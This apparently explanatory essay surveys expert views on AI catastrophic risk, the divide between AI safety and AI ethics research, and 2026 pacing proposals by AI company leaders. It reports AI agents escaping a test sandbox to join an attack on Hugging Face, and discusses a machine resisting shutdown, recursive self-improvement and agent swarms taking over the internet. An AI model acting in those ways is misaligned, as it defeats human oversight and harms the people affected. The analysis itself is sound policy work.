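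*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in 37 countries, found a similar mixture. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. After three rounds, they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than extinction. Participants also needed experience or publications in AI governance and risk, so people who consider the subject overblown were unlikely to qualify. Even this group had no common priority. Only 26.8% put the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, among their top three concerns. The first international report on AI safety for governments stated in 2024 that its own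 experts also ["continue to disagree"](*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*) about the risks.

### The sceptics' case

Some critics think surveys of this kind ask the wrong question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will matter about as much as electricity did and will take decades to have its full effect. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products and other organisations must learn to use them. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and other institutions where mistakes can do serious harm to be especially slow to hand decisions to AI.

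Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that the harm a system can do, however clever it is, depends on what people let it affect, and that people can limit this by monitoring it and giving it only the access it needs. They object to the classic story of catastrophe, in which an AI pursues a badly chosen goal until it destroys humanity, because somebody would first have to give the AI great power without checking that it was reliable in smaller matters. They consider estimates of extinction risk too poorly grounded to guide policy, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure. They also warn that concentrating control of AI would create its own dangers.

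Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that many professionals began using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to approve. AI companies can also use a new system for their own research before anyone else adopts it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily delay the most dangerous developments.

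An incident in July 2026 partly supports each side. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents got out of a supposedly isolated environment and took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. No customer had adopted the system, so slow adoption offered no protection. But the failure was in access and monitoring, where Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to concentrate.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, has different reasons for doubt. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field. He thinks that language models learn to predict text but lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a proper understanding of the physical world, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. In his view, machines with that level of intelligence will need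 a different design, and engineers can build limits into their goals and make them safer gradually, as they did with jet engines. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

Stuart Russell answered the last point in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. He argued that a machine told only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if it has no desire to dominate, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine with such a simple goal and no safeguards, and that designers could correct the fault. They therefore disagree partly about whether engineers and companies will find such faults before the faults do serious harm.

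LeCun's criticism of language models is a better reason to expect human-level AI later than to put the risk at zero, because a different design could also be dangerous. The agents in the Hugging Face attack carried out a complicated operation together. He may still be right about human-level intelligence, but the attack shows that systems with the weaknesses he describes can already do harm that nobody intended.

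### After the intrusions of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at other developers brought fears of losing control of AI to a much wider audience. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

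Other insiders gave estimates in interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a figure he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges its sample is not representative. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and many of them worked on safety.

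Statements like these show that worried people spoke up, but seldom that they had changed their minds. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, is a partial exception. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he "now" saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) had already listed his p(doom) as about 50%, so he may mainly have changed his mind about how soon the danger will come.

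In early October, the technology site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even so, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping this development.

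Both figures are higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. That may be a real change, but the surveys used different questions and samples, and neither of the new ones has an earlier round for comparison. The results are also better evidence of what people want done about the risk than of how large it is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is better suited to measuring change because it surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact in April and May 2026. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this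 by 2028. Superforecasters were the sceptical group on AI risk in 2022, so their doubts about the danger evidently don't come simply from expecting slow progress.

Some of the panel's questions ask what share of panellists will later choose a particular description of events, not how likely the events are. The institute corrected its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that it had presented one such answer, 23%, as the probability of the events themselves.

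The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth round, which forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The institute collected these forecasts in late spring, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Asking the same people the same question again would give the first direct measurement of whether the incidents changed expert opinion.

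## Are AI safety and AI ethics researchers becoming one community?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers now study many of the same problems, but they are still largely separate groups. They rarely write papers together, and most of their papers never mention the other field.

### The dispute

Many ethics researchers believe that talk of future catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as when a hospital algorithm refers too few Black patients for extra care. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction argument. Its proponents say that people harmed by AI today are being told to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative dangers.

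Some prominent safety advocates have given ethics researchers reason to think their concerns are treated as secondary. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, other issues will no longer matter. The same year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Both may be right about which outcome is worse, but that doesn't settle how to divide money and attention between the two sets of problems.

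Safety researchers usually reply that both kinds of harm need work and share causes. Nobody fully understands how large models reach their answers, for example, and competition pushes companies to release them early. Some safety researchers also complain that calls for justice or inclusion are rarely specific enough for an engineer to know what to change in a model.

### Has safety crowded out ethics?

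Conference papers give the distraction argument little support. In Silva's count, safety's share of papers rose about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, while ethics' share stayed between 5% and 7%. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, although safety papers overtook them in 2025. At the seven general conferences on machine learning and language, ethics' share fell somewhat, to 4.2% by 2025. Ethics might have grown faster without the boom in safety, but that can't be determined from paper counts.

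Critics also care about money and political influence, which paper counts don't measure. Silva and Serena Oduro argue that companies now act according to the safety community's definition of danger. Frontier developers' safety frameworks set out precautions against weapons, hacking and loss of control, but most have no threshold for discrimination. The exceptions are NVIDIA, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

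Research on racial harm did not move into the main conferences the way safety research did. Silva found 254 papers with race as a substantial or central topic. Three specialist ethics conferences published 55% of them, though they published only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. The four machine-learning conferences published 30 of the 254. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract, six of them only in passing, and none named Black communities.

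This pattern arises partly because Silva and Oduro normally classified social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this, and they also checked the wording of every abstract, whatever its class. Only three of the 254 papers described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Even within ethics, only about 6% of papers address race. The study covers only titles and abstracts, so it misses anything discussed later in a paper.

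Several of the 254 papers study tools that safety researchers also use. These papers report that toxic-language filters, and some methods of training models to behave well, work badly for speakers of African American English. They present this as an ethics problem, so a safety team that reads only safety papers could easily miss the evidence that its own safeguard is hurting people.

### How much safety work is about the future?

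Much research under the name of AI safety concerns systems that already exist. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorted 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, into eight kinds of risk. The papers were selected from a November 2023 search of two academic databases and from papers that cite, or are cited by, influential safety work. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that make a classifier unreliable. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some of its papers discussed existential risk directly.

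Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this research as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer. They do not dismiss existential risk, but they worry that treating it as the whole of AI safety drives away people who would work on other safety problems. It may also lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to oppose safety measures in general.

Their method made this conclusion more likely. The search accepted any AI paper with a word beginning with "robust", which engineers use for ordinary reliability, and left out the online forums where people worried about catastrophe do much of their writing. But even in Silva's count, which leaves out most ordinary reliability research, only 1.3% of safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk, though a paper's topic doesn't show why it was written.

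### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a more fundamental criticism, that the study of existential risk rests on values few people hold. They trace its most influential work to three beliefs:

- Transhumanism: it would be valuable for people to become, or give way to, beings with much longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism: the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding happy people makes the world better.
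- Strong longtermism: in at least some decisions, what matters most is the effect on the very distant future.

Together, these beliefs lead to conclusions that would surprise most people. Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. A humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would fall into the same category as one that died out in a nuclear war.

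Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism. They add that the field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and that very rich donors supply much of its money. They accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they object to letting a small group decide for everyone which risks are worth taking. One of their examples is Bostrom's case for guarding against catastrophe with extremely intrusive surveillance, which an authoritarian state could abuse.

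They suggest studying how catastrophes happen separately from the question of which futures are desirable. They also suggest that researchers state their moral assumptions openly and that citizens deliberate about the resulting policies.

Cremer and Kemp argue that these scholars seek influence and have it, with the British government and the United Nations among their audiences. This is their answer to the objection that the scholars explore ideas and don't make decisions. They also dispute the claim that newer definitions are neutral because they refer only to the destruction of humanity's "long-term potential". In practice, Cremer and Kemp say, writers still describe that potential in terms of space settlement and enhanced humans.

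The critics concede much more to the reply that extinction would be terrible on almost any moral view, since it would mean immense suffering for people already alive. Anyone who believes AI could kill everyone within a few decades can want to prevent it without any theory about the distant future. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to how the field ranks dangers and chooses remedies than to its concern with extinction.

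It also fits some safety researchers better than others. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) call it an oversimplification to assume that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked at whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and selected those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers about other topics, leaving 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both.

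They scored each author by the keywords in that author's papers. Their network includes the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, and links any two who have written a paper together.

The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group, a share called homophily. Some collaborations would stay within a group even if people chose co-authors at random, so the figure means little until we know how many.

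Links between safety and ethics researchers are about a third as common as they would be by chance. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of the links involving a safety researcher, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher, stay within the group. These percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them, so about 17% of all links are between the groups. Safety researchers account for about 55% of all link ends (each link has two), so random pairing would keep about 51% of links within a group (0.55² + 0.45²) and put the other 49% between the groups.

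This comparison probably exaggerates the divide, because co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper helps determine both their labels. Two researchers with two papers each, one of which they wrote together, will often get the same label even if they chose each other without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions with shuffled labels, but this does not correct the problem. Shuffling breaks the connection between a shared paper and its authors' labels, so the real network looks more divided by comparison.

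They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field. But someone whose papers match only safety keywords cannot share a paper with someone whose papers match only ethics keywords, so every link between the groups must involve at least one author whose work matches both. Such authors make up 51% of those in the network, though many may match both only because of the words they use, not the fields they work in. "Validation" counts as a safety keyword and "transparency" as an ethics keyword, and a paper on almost any subject could contain both.

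Under Silva's narrower definition, most of the papers on the safety side of the network would not count as safety research, and nearly a third would be general machine learning. But the two studies agreed on 81% of ethics papers. The gap in the network may therefore be more between ethics and technical research in general than between people worried about bias and people worried about catastrophe.

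Roytburg and Miller also measured the distance between the two groups by counting steps along chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Within seven steps, pairs from different groups were about as well connected as pairs from the same group.

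The connections between the two groups depend heavily on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the groups. The figure is still 52.9% when the group labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence would exist between any two groups in a network with such well-connected authors. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%.

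The divide is real but probably smaller than 83.1% suggests. The network combines data from all six years, so it cannot show whether the groups are moving closer together.

### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study compares what the two fields work on. It covers 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 come from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018 and 1,780 are safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The table lists some of the problems that appear in both sets of papers.

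| Shared problem | Typical concern in AI ethics | Typical concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Whether people can understand and challenge a decision | Whether researchers can monitor and control the model |
| Misleading tests | Whether outcomes are fair | Whether tests reveal failures and dangerous abilities |
| Weak governance | Who is accountable for harm | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
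| Undisclosed training data | Use of copyrighted or abusive material | What the model memorises |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether the system stays fair | Whether it still works |

Each field also has concerns that the other almost ignores. Ethics researchers study algorithmic management of workers and automated decisions that people have no way to appeal. Safety researchers study AI systems that collude with one another or improve themselves.

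AI safety and AI ethics overlap in subject matter much more than they engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of papers as "disengaged", meaning low on both scores. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but that is too harsh for many of these papers. There may have been no reason to mention ethics in a paper on mislabelled images, for example.

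Of the other 163 papers, 32 reject the other field's approach, 72 discuss both fields' concerns without really engaging with the other side, and 59 engage with the disagreements and look for common ground. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side (1.48% compared with 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to combine the two fields' ideas. The numbers are small, and the categories are hard to apply. The researchers' own judgments initially agreed only moderately with the model's scores, and agreement improved after the researchers revised some of their judgments in light of the model's reasoning.

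Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the two fields collaborate on shared problems without trying to merge or settle their philosophical differences. They think a merger may be impractical, and even undesirable if it discourages independent lines of research. Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in less confrontation. However, the proposal still allows confrontation where the two sides want incompatible things.

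They suggest studying how safeguards interfere with each other, as when filters for toxic language treat some groups unfairly. They also suggest working out what tests can establish, since researchers on both sides complain that benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to. A third suggestion concerns the race between developers. Researchers in both fields who write about it largely agree that competition weakens safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation between developers and states credible and enforceable.

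### One measure, different reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had already proposed something similar for policy. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties support the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper question open. Stix and Maas recommend it when action is urgent and agreement on principles is a long way off. In their summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they apply it to people focused on near-term and long-term problems, a division close to the one between ethics and safety.

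AI ethics and AI safety researchers could support the same law without agreeing about the risk of extinction. For example, a law might give independent auditors access to every frontier model for 30 days before release. An ethics researcher could support it because the auditors would find out whether the model treats some groups worse than others, and a safety researcher because the auditors would find out whether it helps people make weapons.

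If an agreement didn't specify what to test, safety and ethics researchers would disagree again as soon as the auditors had to divide up the 30 days. An agreement that required both kinds of test, with a minimum number of days for each, would survive that disagreement.

Stix and Maas recognise this sort of weakness. They call such agreements a stopgap and warn that a badly drafted one may produce only another vague principle, such as "ensure responsible AI development". They also admit that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the underlying debates are hard to resolve. Someone who expects decades of warning could reasonably prefer to argue about principles first.

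### Topics and people

The topics that safety and ethics researchers study are probably converging faster than the researchers themselves. Ethics researchers have begun to study jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the poisoning of training data, both of which safety researchers have long studied. A large part of the work that combines the two fields is about how to teach AI systems human values, and hardly any of it is about technical robustness.

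The fields still rely on very different evidence, however. Only 11% of the safety papers in Silva's sample mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and the safety figure hardly changed between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. About 1% of safety papers and 10.5% of ethics papers included studies of people. Researchers in both fields may work on "misuse", for example, but a safety researcher might measure how often an attack succeeds while an ethics researcher might interview its victims.

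More AI safety and AI ethics researchers now attend the same conferences, mainly because ethics research has spread beyond its own conferences. The share of ethics papers appearing at the three specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025. Safety papers rarely appear at those three conferences, which had only 63 in six years.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring both groups together at its conference. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) welcomed such meetings, and some thought the two communities had the same goals despite their different methods. But one felt that safety still dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another found the attempts to connect the two superficial. A few interviews can't show how common these views are, though they suggest that a shared venue isn't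 enough. Roytburg and Miller recommend conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both sides.

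## What do the joint statements agree on, and where do their signatories part?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that the world should work to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. None of them signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause or the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans for limiting or slowing AI. Two members of Congress proposed a ban, and one of President Trump's advisers accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors.

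The table compares nine of the best-known joint texts. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, like Hinton and LeCun, are computer scientists who have won the Turing Award.

| Text | What it calls for | Who signed | Who notably did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | 23 principles, including strict control of self-improving AI | Thousands of people, including Hassabis, Bengio, Russell and Musk | Companies as such |
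| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, LeCun |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio, Russell | LeCun |
| "Managing AI Risks", October 2023 (in *Science*, May 2024) | At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use, and government powers to halt dangerous development | About two dozen academics, including Hinton, Bengio and Yao | Heads of frontier developers |
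| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023 | Red lines, such as no AI that copies or improves itself without human approval | Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, Bengio and Russell | Heads of American frontier developers |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Shared priorities for safety research | Researchers from universities, public institutes and rival companies | No open call for signatures |
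| Call for red lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk |
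| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Pacing of the most capable AI | Employees of AI companies | Their employers |

### Does broad support require vague wording?

The pause letter called on every AI developer to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

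The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, is far vaguer. Its single sentence of 22 words gives nobody a task or a deadline. According to the Center, the organisers kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Of the first 50 signatories listed, 20 worked for companies developing AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A US congressman, a climate campaigner and researchers from China and Russia also signed.

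These two texts suggest that people sign more readily when the wording is vague. The Asilomar Principles support this too. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of conference attendees accepted, a rule that removes anything controversial. One surviving principle called for "strict safety and control measures" on AI that improves itself, but didn't specify them.

But the two texts in the table with the most signatures are also among the most demanding. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, and more than 100,000 have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. Almost anyone could sign, so these counts are a poor guide to expert opinion, but they do show that a definite demand can attract people with very little else in common.

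More demanding statements lose the support of those who would have to comply. No head of a leading American developer signed the call for red lines or the call for a prohibition, although some less senior people did, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who signed the call for red lines.

The Singapore Consensus is more detailed than most of the other texts, yet researchers from competing companies, and from both China and the United States, contributed to it. It sets out research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them in use, none of which requires anyone to give up a product or a competitive lead. Agreement therefore seems to depend more on what signatories would have to give up than on how precise the wording is, as it did with mirror life. Nine texts are a small sample, though, and the Future of Life Institute organised three of them, so its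 choices about what to ask for affect the pattern.

The joint statements have not become steadily more specific, since the 2023 pause letter is still the most exact. But their demands about self-improving AI have become clearer. In March 2024, the Chinese and Western scientists at the Beijing dialogue replaced the "strict measures" of 2017 with a rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing a waiting period measured in days, but only on his own behalf.

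### What a signature shows

Elon Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he registered xAI, an AI company that later trained models more powerful than GPT-4. He may have signed sincerely, wanting everyone to stop but not wanting to be left behind if they didn't. In the pace-or-race game, a developer with little trust in its rivals behaves this way, so a signature is a poor guide to whether someone would stop alone.

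A missing signature can mislead too. LeCun declined to sign the pause letter because he rejected its premise, while Yudkowsky declined because he thought six months was far too short. Hinton still worked at Google when the letter appeared, left that May, and has since signed several of the other texts. He may have changed his mind or only become freer to speak.

Signatures have one use that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to create common knowledge, so that experts who took the danger seriously would know how many others did, and know that the others knew it too. This changes nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it could help in a Stag Hunt, because a developer who learns that its rival also fears a catastrophe has more reason to expect restraint.

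Endorsements on social media show even less. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Musk replied, "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers should pace frontier development and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that Anthropic had promised. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman's reply is more useful because outsiders can check whether evaluators have received the access he promised.

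### Amodei's case for pacing by law

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that one or two extra years of research before AI becomes critically powerful would greatly reduce the risk.

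Two things changed his mind about speed. The first is that AI, he writes, has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He made this forecast in September 2026, so readers can check it by September 2027.

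His September plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to start on voluntary standards without waiting for legislation, and the United States to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

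The essay of 30 November turns much of this into an outline for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Risk assessment. Companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they first use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
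2. Testing and audits. A government agency, or third parties with its approval, would test models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its internal use or further training.
3. Embedded evaluators. Independent people with access close to an employee's would check whether a company's precautions work in practice.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
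5. Standards that rise with capability. The authorities could stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the law.

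The waiting period is the most original of the five. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). If each model has to wait *D* days before it helps to build its successor, at most about 365/*D* such steps fit in a year. That allows six steps with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, and 26 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on itself.

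So the rule limits the number of steps, however good AI becomes at research, but not the size of each one. If companies need several months to build a new generation anyway, the rule will hardly slow them down at first. It would matter only if AI cut that time to weeks. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable", unless the law added them up.

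Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposal is too weak because nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to a comment quoted by Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site. Amodei can answer that the regulator could lengthen the wait and, under the fifth principle, stop a dangerous model altogether. A legislature that shared Yoon's concern could also choose a larger number than 90.

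Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object more fundamentally that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so a regulator that judges models one by one will approve some that it should have stopped. Companies would then continue as before, but with official approval. A longer wait wouldn't solve this. Amodei's best reply is that embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and that slower progress would leave time to develop better tests. Until those tests exist, a regulator could refuse approval whenever the evidence is unclear, but that would come close to the pause that Amodei opposes.

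Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports the principles but doubts that they will bind a company that wants to evade them. He thinks a developer could easily meet a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. He also says that companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. In October 2026 its representatives were quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill much narrower than the essay. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's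 control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other part of the government could suspend a model's development or use. The bill would also override some state laws.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called that draft "pretty reasonable" in October, though weaker than a competing bill in the House. He later praised the November essay but argued that Anthropic had acted in Washington like a company seeking as little oversight as possible. He suggested drafting the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking the company to publicly support or oppose it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities, and he will have a chance to act on that promise when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

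### Altman and Brockman's limits relative to people

Hours after Amodei published his November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It addresses a problem that Amodei's five principles do not. Altman and Brockman argue that even if a superintelligence pursues exactly the goals its developers intend, people could still lose control of it, because they would not understand what it was doing or be able to judge its advice.

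They propose two principles. The first is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend mainly on monitorability, which is how well people can still follow what a model is doing.

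They suggest combining perplexity with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) to the power −1/*n*. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four words. If it gives every correct word a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, so a lower score means better prediction.

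Perplexity is convenient because developers can measure it while a model is still in training, but it has weaknesses as a legal threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. Perplexity also doesn't show how far a model surpasses people, which is what the limit is meant to restrict. For that, the limit would have to rely mainly on the other tests, which Altman and Brockman don't specify.

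They also don't say where the limit would be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The plan relies on standards shared among developers and gives governments no particular role. Nothing in it would discourage a developer that stayed outside from racing. Altman concedes some of this in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), where he calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot and leaves it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

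The plan is more useful as a response to distrust. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In the pace-or-race example, this is uncertainty about *p*, the probability that the other developer will hold back. OpenAI has decided to publish its own perplexity figures as a first step, which Amodei welcomed, but outsiders can't yet verify them because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

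### A ban on superintelligence

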